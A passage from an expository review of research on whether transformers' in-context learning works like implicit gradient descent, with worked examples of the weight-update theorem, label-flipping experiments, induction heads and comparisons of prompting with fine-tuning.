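The high overlap in corrections is partly a result of high accuracy. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, demonstrations fixed 91.8% of the mistakes that fine-tuning fixed in the smaller model. With demonstrations, the model answered 92.7% of all queries correctly, so the overlap is no more than one would expect from two unrelated methods. On SST5, a harder version with five labels, the overlap was 66.7% compared with an accuracy of 45.0%, which is better evidence of a connection.

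Dai and colleagues also changed attention itself by borrowing momentum, a common refinement of gradient descent that carries part of each earlier step into the next. They added a running average of past value vectors to the attention output and trained a language model of 350 million weights with this change. Its accuracy on six in-context tasks averaged 54.7%, compared with 51.9% for an ordinary model. They took this as support for their theory, but they also note that the running average makes the model attend more to recent text, which earlier work had found helpful. That could explain the improvement whether or not attention performs gradient descent.

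### Untrained models get similar scores

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length 1 before calculating how much it changed, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Suppose the original output is a vector $z$ of length 1. Add to it two random vectors, $r$ and $r'$, which are each $\sqrt{3}$ long and perpendicular to $z$ and to each other. Both results have length 2, so scaling halves them, and the measured changes become

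$$\frac{z + r}{2} - z = \frac{r - z}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{z + r'}{2} - z = \frac{r' - z}{2}$$

Both now contain $-z/2$, and their cosine similarity is 0.25. Two pieces of pure noise thus score higher than either model that Dai and colleagues tested. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They then ran the same test on models that had never been trained. Such models can't learn in context, so any similarity they show can't come from a learning algorithm picked up in training. Averaged over five datasets, the corrected similarity of attention outputs was about 0.09 for both the trained model and a completely untrained one. It was 0.12 for an untrained model that kept only the trained word vectors and normalisation layers.

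Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, which holds for attention outputs but not quite for attention within the query. On a corrected version of the second measure, which compares changes in attention rather than the attention itself, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the completely untrained one 0.15. The trained model was clearly ahead on three of the five datasets, so some resemblance to fine-tuning may be real, though weak.

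The order in which a model computes its layers is another reason to doubt that demonstrations fine-tune the whole model. Fine-tuning uses backpropagation, which measures the error at the model's output and passes it back through the layers to work out how each weight should change. The change to an early layer therefore depends on all the layers after it. When a model reads a prompt, information only travels forwards. The demonstrations can affect the fifth layer only through what the first four have computed, not through anything computed in later layers. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint layer causality.

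To test whether it matters, they designed a version of gradient descent that respects it. Each layer predicts the next token using the model's ordinary output step and is updated using only the error in that prediction. This version resembled in-context learning more than ordinary fine-tuning did. The similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of the changes in attention from 0.267 to 0.336, but these scores are still low. The new version also makes much larger updates, and they couldn't rule out that this explains part of the gain.

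None of this affects von Oswald and colleagues' construction, because "gradient descent" means something different there. Their transformers take gradient steps on a small linear model, whose gradient is a simple sum that one layer can compute in a forward pass. Dai and colleagues mean gradient steps on the whole transformer. Deutch and colleagues argue that evidence for gradient descent on the small model doesn't support the claim about the whole transformer, and that seems right. They also point out that their measures assume gradient descent in every layer, so the measures could miss a model that does it in only a few.

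### A theorem for any prompt

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem that five of its six authors proved earlier that year. The theorem does not assume linear attention or require the prompt to contain demonstrations.

The theorem concerns a transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by an MLP. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. Let $A(C, x)$ be the attention layer's output for the last token $x$ when the context $C$ comes before it, and $A(x)$ the output for the same token on its own. The difference, $\Delta A = A(C, x) - A(x)$, is the context's entire effect on what the MLP receives. Now remove the context and change the matrix by

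$$\Delta W = \frac{(W \Delta A)\,A(x)^T}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

The block's output for $x$ stays exactly the same. The proof is short. Since $A(x)^T A(x) = \lVert A(x)\rVert^2$, the denominator cancels:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(x) + W \Delta A = W A(C, x)$$

The MLP's first multiplication gives the same result in both cases, and so does everything after it. This requires only that $A(x)$ isn't zero. The change $\Delta W$ is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

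An example with two-number vectors shows how this works. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A(C, x) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the context, the first multiplication gives $W A(C, x) = (3, 7)$. The context moved the attention output by $\Delta A = (2, 0)$, so $W \Delta A = (2, 4)$. Since $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2 = 2$, the formula gives

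$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix multiplied by $A(x) = (1, 1)$ is again $(3, 7)$, this time with no context.

Many other matrices would also work. A 2026 revision of the proof shows that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries and does not change how inputs perpendicular to $A(x)$ are processed.

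The proof doesn't depend on what the context says or how the network got its weights, so the theorem holds even for a nonsense prompt or a network with random weights. It also holds if a recurrent layer, which reads text one token at a time, replaces attention. The five researchers take this generality to mean that in-context learning owes less to attention than to the ability of ordinary neural networks to convert a change of input into a change of weights. It could equally mean that the theorem doesn't distinguish learning from any other effect a prompt might have. This second reading seems safer, since a prompt that merely confuses the model also has an implicit weight update.

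The experiments that came with the theorem used small transformers trained on linear regression, with inputs of two numbers. In one, the researchers tracked $\Delta W$ as the model read more of the context. Each new demonstration changed $\Delta W$ less than the one before, which they compared to gradient descent converging. However, softmax attention computes an average, and an average tends to move less with each item added, so the changes would probably shrink somewhat anyway.

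In the other, they fine-tuned the MLP's matrix on the same demonstrations, one at a time, and compared the error on a new query with the error under the implicit update. Averaged over 100 trials, the two errors fell in similar but not identical ways. By the theorem, the block with the implicit update gives the same answer as the ordinary block with its prompt, so this is another comparison of in-context learning with fine-tuning, on a task the network had been specially trained for.

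### Extending the theorem to Llama and Gemma

The blocks in working language models also contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalisation steps, which rescale vectors to a standard size. A skip connection carries the context's effect around the MLP as well as into it, so changing the MLP's first matrix can't reproduce the whole effect. The original theorem accounts for the rest by also changing a bias, a stored vector that the MLP adds at the end.

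Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to any token in the sequence, any block in the network, and blocks that normalise their inputs. Each position gets its own weight update. They checked their formulas on a transformer with five blocks, trained on linear regression, and its predictions with context closely matched those made without context after the weight updates.

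Many current models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, have no such bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found other places to put the remainder. Let $v_C$ and $v$ be the vectors that reach the MLP part of a Gemma block with and without the context, and $z_C$ and $z$ the same vectors after normalisation. The block's output is

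$$v_C + m \odot f(W_{\text{gate}}\,z_C,\; W_{\text{up}}\,z_C)$$

where $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are two parallel input matrices, $f$ is the rest of the MLP, $m$ is a stored vector that scales the result, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Three changes reproduce this output without the context:

$$\Delta W_{\text{gate}} = \frac{W_{\text{gate}}(z_C - z)\,z^T}{\lVert z\rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{up}} = \frac{W_{\text{up}}(z_C - z)\,z^T}{\lVert z\rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta m = \frac{v_C - v}{f(W_{\text{gate}}\,z_C,\; W_{\text{up}}\,z_C)}$$

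The last division is also entry by entry. The first two changes have the same form as the original $\Delta W$ and make $f$ give the same result as before. The third makes up for what the skip connection would have carried.

A Llama block doesn't have the scaling vector $m$ at the end. There the MLP's last matrix takes up the remainder, through another rank-one change:

$$\Delta W_{\text{down}} = \frac{(v_C - v)\,y^T}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

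where $y$ is the vector that this matrix multiplies. The same approach covers Falcon, Mistral and Qwen, as well as models that send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs. It would fail for a block that normalised its output and had no adjustable scale afterwards, but Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built that way.

They tested the formulas on Gemma 3 and Falcon. In one test, the prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The original Gemma model received the prompt, while a copy received no prompt but had new weight changes applied before each token. With 32-bit arithmetic, the two chose the same token every time. With the less precise 16-bit format common in practice, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the formulas raised this to 100%. The method also worked when the prompt included an image.

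So the theorem isn't an artefact of toy networks. But the way the second copy gets its weights limits what we can learn from the match. The procedure first runs the original model on the full prompt and records the output of every block. It then adjusts the copy's weights block by block until each output agrees with the recorded one. The copy gives the right tokens because the procedure fitted it to the original's outputs, so the match doesn't explain how the prompt affected those outputs.

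Whoever computes the weight changes also chooses where to put them. In principle, the last layer alone could absorb the whole prompt, although rounding errors make this difficult in practice. Goldwaser and colleagues write that showing that weights can absorb a prompt "does not imply that the transformer explicitly executes this exact learning algorithm".

### Gradient descent on a loss made to fit

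The theorem's authors also describe the implicit updates as gradient descent. Suppose a model reads the context tokens $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ one after another, and let $W_i$ be the matrix that stands in for the first $i$ of them. Let $u_i$ be the attention output for $x$ when those $i$ tokens come before it, so that $u_0$ is $A(x)$. Each new token changes the matrix by one step:

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\Delta_i, \qquad h = \frac{1}{\lVert u_0\rVert^2}$$

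$$\Delta_i = W_0\,(u_i - u_{i+1})\,u_0^T$$

This is a gradient step with learning rate $h$ on the loss $L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^T W)$. The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries of $\Delta_i$ and $W$, so the gradient of the loss is $\Delta_i$.

However, the gradient of $\mathrm{trace}(M^T W)$ is $M$ for any matrix $M$, so any sequence of additive changes is gradient descent on some series of linear losses. For example, suppose a single weight changes arbitrarily from 0 to 5 and then to $-3$. With a learning rate of 1, the first change is a gradient step on the loss $-5w$ and the second is a step on $8w$.

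Ordinarily, researchers choose the loss before training, and its minimum is where the model fits the training examples best. We can write down the theorem's loss only after working out how the attention output changed. This loss has no minimum, changes with every token, and doesn't compare a prediction with a correct answer. Goldwaser and colleagues, who derive the same form for Llama and Gemma blocks, reasonably call it a "pseudo-loss". The theorem therefore doesn't show that the model is reducing its error on the demonstrations, as von Oswald and colleagues showed for their networks.

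### A new update for every token

The formula for $\Delta W$ contains $A(x)$, so the update depends on the token that the model is processing. A second query in the two-number example shows what this means. Suppose its attention output without context is $(1, -1)$, and the same context moves it to $(3, -1)$. The correct result of the first multiplication is then $W(3, -1) = (3, 5)$. But the updated matrix from the first query gives

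$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is what the model would have computed with no context at all. The second query needs an update of its own, with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(2, -2)$.

Each token of a model's answer also needs a new set of weight changes. In the Mars weather forecast, each set had to incorporate both the prompt and the text written so far. Fine-tuning, or training on poisoned data, instead produces one set of weights that the model uses for every later input.

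With linear attention, a single stored change can do the job, because the fast-weight matrix built from the demonstrations doesn't depend on the query. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, proved that storing this matrix as an extra term in the layer reproduces the prompt's effect exactly, whatever input follows:

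$$b_{KV} = W_K^T X'^T X' W_V$$

Chen and colleagues write tokens as rows, so the order differs from the formulas above. The extra term is necessary because changing the existing key and value matrices can't have the same effect. If the input were all zeros, their contribution would still be zero, while the prompt's contribution generally isn't. For models with softmax attention, Chen and colleagues offer only an approximate version, which kept some of the information from the prompt in tests on GPT-2.

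Mazzawi and colleagues looked for a similar shortcut in standard models, a single change that works tolerably for many inputs. They run the model on a set of examples with and without an instruction $I$, and record the attention output $a_i$ without it and the difference $\delta_i$ that it makes. The average of the differences becomes a vector to add to the model. The matrix change is the one that comes closest, in total squared error, to doing what each example needs:

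$$\Delta(I) = \Big(\sum_i W \delta_i a_i^T\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

For the two queries above, this gives a matrix with rows $(2, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$, which fits both exactly. With vectors of two numbers, a single matrix usually can't fit three queries exactly.

The group applied this layer by layer to Gemma 3 with a billion weights, adding small steps and a penalty on large changes. The accuracies were:

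| Task | Original model with the prompt | Changed model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |

Ten examples were enough for arithmetic. The method also taught the model to rewrite toxic comments. It left slightly less toxicity than the prompt did (6.2% against 6.7%), but the rewritten comments were less close to the reference versions. The model did well on the invented dictionary when the questions had the same wording as those used to compute the weight change, but accuracy dropped sharply when the wording was different.

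## The case that pretrained language models do something else

The proofs about linear attention don't cover pretrained language models, which learn from ordinary text without special training on sequences of demonstrations. The theorem about weight changes applies to these models, but it doesn't show that they learn from the demonstrations in their prompts.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that researchers have treated two different claims as one. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, there are some transformer weights for which in-context learning amounts to gradient descent. The stronger claim is that this is true for any weights that ordinary pretraining produces and for any well-defined task. Von Oswald et al. and Akyürek et al. gave good evidence for the weaker claim, but only the stronger one is about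 the models people use.

Most of the gap comes from differences in training. Both groups trained and tested their networks on the same kind of prompt, whereas language models train mostly on text that looks nothing like a list of inputs paired with answers.

### Arguments from the weights

Shen and colleagues also looked for von Oswald and colleagues' construction in a real model, Meta's LLaMA-7B. The construction's key and query matrices, which keep only a token's input, are almost all zeros. LLaMA's token vectors have 4,096 entries. If the input and the answer each take up that many, the matrices have 8,192 rows and columns and only 4,096 nonzero entries, so more than 99.99% of the entries are zero. Shen and colleagues counted the LLaMA weights that fall below various small thresholds and found a far smaller share near zero than the construction requires.

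This is a weak argument, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. A matrix that keeps one direction and drops the other can look like either of these:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second is the first with the axes rotated by 45 degrees. It does the same job but contains no zeros. So the measurement shows that LLaMA doesn't contain the construction as written, but nobody expected it to. LLaMA could still contain a rotated version.

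Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, from training step 310,000 to step 380,000. Its weights kept changing, but its in-context learning stayed about equally good. They conclude that a proof about one setting of the weights isn't enough. That is fair, although many different settings can perform the same computation.

### The order of the demonstrations

Their best theoretical argument is a short proof by contradiction. Let $M_\Theta(x)$ be the output of a model with weights $\Theta$ for the query $x$.

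1. Suppose that in-context learning is equivalent to some learning algorithm. Then a model with its original weights $\Theta_0$ that reads the demonstrations $S$ before the query gives the same output as a model that the algorithm has trained on $S$ and that sees only the query: $M_{\Theta_0}(S, x) = M_{\Theta_S}(x)$.
2. Put the same demonstrations in two different orders, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$. Step 1 holds for both, so subtracting gives
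$$M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_A, x) - M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_B, x) = M_{\Theta_{\sigma_A}}(x) - M_{\Theta_{\sigma_B}}(x)$$
3. Gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples. An average doesn't depend on the order, so the right-hand side is zero.
4. Real language models often change their answers when someone reorders the demonstrations, so the left-hand side isn't zero.

The same reasoning applies if the algorithm trains only a small model inside the transformer. The proof is valid, but it rules out only exact equivalence. A model that ran gradient descent on its demonstrations and also gave extra weight to recent text would fail the test.

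Shen and colleagues also raise an obvious reply to their own argument. Some versions of gradient descent update the weights after every example, so their result can depend on the order of the examples. Akyürek and colleagues' construction works this way. In the one-weight model with the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, -4)$, a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, a single step on both examples moves the weight to $-0.6$ in either order. Separate steps give $-1.52$ if $(1, 2)$ comes first and $-0.88$ if it comes second.

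To measure sensitivity to order, the researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations from AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic, in ten different orders and recorded how much the model's output probabilities varied. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same orders, using ordinary gradient descent and two common variants, SGD and Adam, with small batches. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning with any of the three methods. Qwen-7B and GPT-J showed the same pattern.

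This partly answers the reply. However, fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the data, with measurements every 20 passes, and it became less sensitive to the order of the examples as training went on. A transformer that updates an internal model once per demonstration makes something closer to a single pass, where the order should matter most.

### Fine-tuning LLaMA on the same examples

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues compared how in-context learning and fine-tuning affect the model's output. They used four classification datasets and gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight demonstrations. They also fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations, at four learning rates, until it converged. Some runs updated the whole model, while others updated only the value matrix of one layer near the middle or end, because earlier work suggested that an internal model might be there.

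Besides accuracy, they compared the ten tokens that each version of the model considered most likely. Two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders served as a baseline. The prompted and fine-tuned models agreed much less than the two prompts did. In most set-ups, in-context learning was also more accurate, and it improved faster as demonstrations were added. Fine-tuning needed far more examples to reach a similar level:

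| Fine-tuning accuracy with | AGNews | SST-2 | CB | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 512 examples | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

With a single demonstration, a different version of fine-tuning came close to in-context learning on each dataset, but the output probabilities still did not match.

The results are good evidence that a prompt doesn't act like ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about whether gradient descent happens inside the model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that two hundred passes over eight examples lead to overfitting, and a model with 32 layers couldn't take anywhere near that many steps while reading a prompt. Shen and colleagues also couldn't search every part of the model for a hidden learner. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis" and concede that their universal version of it may be too strong.

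Two of the three researchers repeated the comparison on newer models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared the outputs of the attention layers after prompting with those after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The outputs were most alike in the first and last layers and differed most in the middle ones, where the researchers would expect a model to process the demonstrations as a set. With four examples from AGNews, Qwen3-4B was about equally accurate either way (30% with the prompt, 28% after fine-tuning), but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.13 with the prompt and 0.52 after fine-tuning.

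They then trained the model to reproduce the attention outputs that the prompt had caused, before fine-tuning it as usual. On SST-2, this raised accuracy from 65% with fine-tuning alone to 90%, compared with 85% for the prompt. Changing the weights can therefore reproduce much of a prompt's effect, as the work on weight changes suggests, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples has a different effect. This fits with Deutch and colleagues' finding that the similarity scores once offered as evidence of implicit gradient descent are about as high in untrained models.

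### Working out which task the prompt shows

If pretrained models don't run gradient descent on their demonstrations, the demonstrations must help for another reason. The oldest rival account is that the model already learned the task during pretraining and uses the demonstrations to identify it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

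They assume that every pretraining document has a hidden concept, which determines how its text tends to continue. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far. A prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and then starts a sentence about Marie Curie, calls for the same inference. The model's prediction averages over the concepts $\theta$ that might explain the prompt:

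$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

Each demonstration shifts the average towards concepts that make that demonstration likely. Suppose there are only two concepts, the right one starts with a probability of 10%, and every demonstration is four times as likely under the right concept as under the other. The right concept's probability rises to 88% after three demonstrations and 99% after five.

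Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of demonstrations grows, the prediction becomes the best possible one under the right concept. The main condition is that the evidence in each demonstration outweighs the confusion caused by the prompt's odd format (biographies don't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi"). The proof also assumes that the pretraining data includes the right concept, so the model never learns a new task.

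To test the theory, they generated a small artificial text collection with hidden concepts of this kind. Networks trained on it learned in context and did better with more and longer demonstrations. When the training text lacked the concept structure, this ability largely failed to emerge. LSTMs, an older kind of network with no attention layers, also learned in context, so gradient steps in attention can't explain their ability. The networks were also sensitive to the order of the demonstrations. A perfect Bayesian reasoner that treated demonstrations as independent wouldn't be, so this sensitivity counts against the idealized version of the Bayesian account as well.

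A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept that the model already has. According to the post, every part of a prompt can help, including the inputs, the set of labels and the format. If so, demonstrations might still help when their labels are wrong.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested whether correct labels matter by replacing them with random ones in the demonstrations. They used 26 datasets and six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. With 16 demonstrations, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions. In several set-ups, demonstrations with only wrong labels still gave more than 90% of the improvement that correctly labelled ones did.

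Other changes lowered performance more. When the group took the inputs from unrelated text, most set-ups lost between 3 and 16 points. When they used random English words as labels, models that predict the label directly lost between 5 and 16 points. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed.

The models' success with random labels shows that they barely used the pairing of inputs and answers, but it doesn't rule out the gradient-descent account. Random labels would normally ruin a training set. But a pretrained model has already learned a good deal about sentiment or news topics, and a small training step on mislabelled examples might train it to use the right set of labels without destroying that knowledge.

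Of the six models, MetaICL should be the most similar to von Oswald and colleagues' networks, because it had received extra training on sequences of demonstrations from many language tasks. Yet it used the labels least, losing at most 0.9 points. The difference may come from the training tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues drew a new random rule for every prompt, so their networks could work it out only from the answers, whereas a model can often recognise a language task from the text alone.

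### When models follow the wrong labels

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated recognising a task from learning one. Recognition uses the inputs and the set of labels but not the pairing between them, so they measured it by assigning labels at random. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, drew a new assignment for each prompt and removed all instructions. A model can then find out what "1" means only from the input-label pairs in the prompt.

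They ran both tests on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. Accuracy with random labels was well above chance even for models with 350 million weights, but hardly improved with larger models or more demonstrations. Accuracy with arbitrary labels started lower and rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. The largest OPT and GPT-3 models needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with arbitrary labels as with real ones. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) later found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models in which they compete more strongly are worse at in-context learning.

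Flipped labels are a harder test, because the model has to override what it learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues at Google gave models 16 demonstrations per class with the labels swapped, then graded the answers against the true labels. A model that follows the demonstrations should score below 50% on a two-way choice.

Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels were flipped. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the larger models, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the flipped labels perfectly, so it mostly followed them. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, which helps to reconcile the results with those of Min and colleagues, whose largest model was GPT-3. Another difference is that flipped labels offer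 a consistent rule to follow, unlike random labels.

Further training can weaken the effect. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models never fell clearly below chance. That may not hold for instruction tuning in general, since text-davinci-002 also belongs to a family of instruction-tuned models. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels restores the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training data contained none. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed inverted labels on film reviews only 52% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

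The restaurant prompt with its labels swapped is a small version of this test. A large enough model may well call the last review positive, and the recognition account doesn't easily explain why. Defenders of that account can say that the model has recognised another familiar task, "give the opposite label". Pan and colleagues allow for something like this, suggesting that learning could be an advanced form of recognition. They also say it could be implicit gradient descent, because their experiments don't show how the model learns.

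The reply is harder to defend when the rules are more unusual, because "recognising a task" then means little more than fitting a rule to examples. Wei and colleagues found that large models could also learn to separate lists of numbers into two classes, called "foo" and "bar", using a linear rule that they could only get from the pairs in the prompt.

### Heads that copy and heads that name the task

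Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that carry out in-context learning. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and predicts whatever came next. If a story has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the text now reads "Ms", the head makes "Okafor" a more likely prediction. One layer records, at each token, which token came before it, and a later layer searches those records for a match with the current token. Pan and colleagues credit work from 2022 with finding induction heads in both small and large models.

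Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained models on artificial sequences and reproduced the sudden drop in training loss that occurs when these heads form. They argue that no special learning algorithm is needed to explain in-context learning. They see it as a predictable result of training on sequences from many different sources, since the model has to work out from the context which source produced the sequence.

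The induction-head and gradient-descent accounts overlap. An induction head that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones would return the answers from the demonstrations most like the query. This is very close to the result of a single gradient step from zero weights, which is a sum of the demonstrations' answers weighted by their similarity to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer network also began by copying information between neighbouring tokens, as the induction-head mechanism does.

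*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found heads that seem to carry the identity of the task. The experiment went as follows:

1. Give the model many prompts for one task, such as naming a word's opposite, and record the average output of each attention head.
2. Give it prompts in which the answers have been shuffled, so that the demonstrations no longer show the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes. Repeat this for every head.
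4. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector for that task.
5. Add this vector to the model's internal state while it processes an unrelated prompt.

The model then performs the task, although the new prompt doesn't demonstrate it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) restates this result for GPT-J and larger models and tests a different way of choosing heads, based on how far each one departs from its average behaviour. For a language task, the two methods agreed on only two of ten heads, but vectors built from either set had an effect, so no single group of heads seems to be essential.

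This experiment is better evidence than a similarity score, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and observed the result. It shows that a model can compress its demonstrations into one vector that works for many queries, but not how the model computed that vector. Recognizing a familiar task would produce a similar vector. A fitting procedure might too, since Akyürek and colleagues could read the weights of a fitted linear model out of their networks' activations.

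### Methods faster than gradient descent

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) accept that transformers fit a model to their demonstrations, but argue that they do so with something like Newton's method rather than gradient descent. Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

The least-squares weights are $S^{-1}X^{T}y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ holds the answers, and $S = X^{T}X$. The difficult part is the inverse. The iterative form of Newton's method starts with a rough guess $M_0$ and improves it by

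$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^{T} y$$

For the demonstrations $(1, 2)$, $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 6)$, $S$ is 14 and $X^{T}y$ is 28. With $M_0 = 0.02$, the weight starts at 0.56 and goes to 0.96, 1.46, 1.86, 1.99 and 1.99995. Each update squares the relative error. Gradient descent with a matching learning rate also reaches 0.56 after one step, but it multiplies the error by 0.72 at every step, so it needs 32 steps to reach 1.99995.

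Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network on regression problems with 20 numbers per input and up to 40 demonstrations. They fitted a separate output step to each layer to see what the network would have predicted there. Each layer from the third to about the ninth improved the prediction by roughly as much as three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. On problems where the loss curved 100 times as steeply in some directions as in others, matching the network took 21 Newton iterations or about 2,000 gradient descent steps.

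They also proved that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can perform $k$ Newton iterations. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that linear attention with simple MLPs can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression too. Both proofs show only that suitable weights exist.

The speed comparison is convincing against plain gradient descent but much less so against GD++, the variant that von Oswald and colleagues needed for their deeper networks, because GD++ also corrects for curvature. Fu and colleagues note that later work found a variant of gradient descent that can mimic Newton's method, and they take this as support for their own view. If gradient descent is defined that broadly, the disagreement is largely about what to call the algorithm. Fu and colleagues don't claim that the network runs Newton's method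 exactly, since another second-order method matched it about as well. Their network was trained only on regression problems, so Shen and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

### How the two ways of learning generalise

Another way to compare in-context learning with training is to give a model the same information by each method and see what it can do with it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. One dataset described fictional celebrities. For those in the test, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name.

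The model got nearly all of these right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning on the same data, which is worse than guessing among the four options. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had come last in its training examples. In-context learning also did much better than fine-tuning on syllogisms about invented words.

The gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning was narrower for reversed comparisons between nonsense words. When the facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge, fine-tuned models also got some reversals right. When the group added a model's in-context inferences to the training data, fine-tuning improved greatly and sometimes outperformed in-context learning.

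Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They attribute earlier contradictory results to unequal comparisons, such as giving one method more examples or stopping fine-tuning too early. They tested models on grammar-defined artificial languages that no model could have seen before. A model had to assign higher probabilities to valid strings than to strings with a single mistake.

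Across 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights, fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language. With enough examples, fine-tuning brought every model close to a perfect score, whereas in-context learning varied widely between models and depended on which symbols the language used. When the grammar changed, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change.

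They also checked whether the same strings were difficult for both methods. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. This resembles Shen and colleagues' result that fine-tuning was most similar to in-context learning when there was one demonstration. The two methods affect a model in similar ways when there are few examples, but their effects differ more as examples are added.

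So neither prompting nor fine-tuning is simply better, and the two generalise differently. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that demonstrations in effect fine-tune the whole model, although all the tests used small models or ones from 2024. They provide almost no evidence against the narrower idea that some layers fit a simple model to the demonstrations, because tests that compare a prompt with fine-tuning would not detect this.

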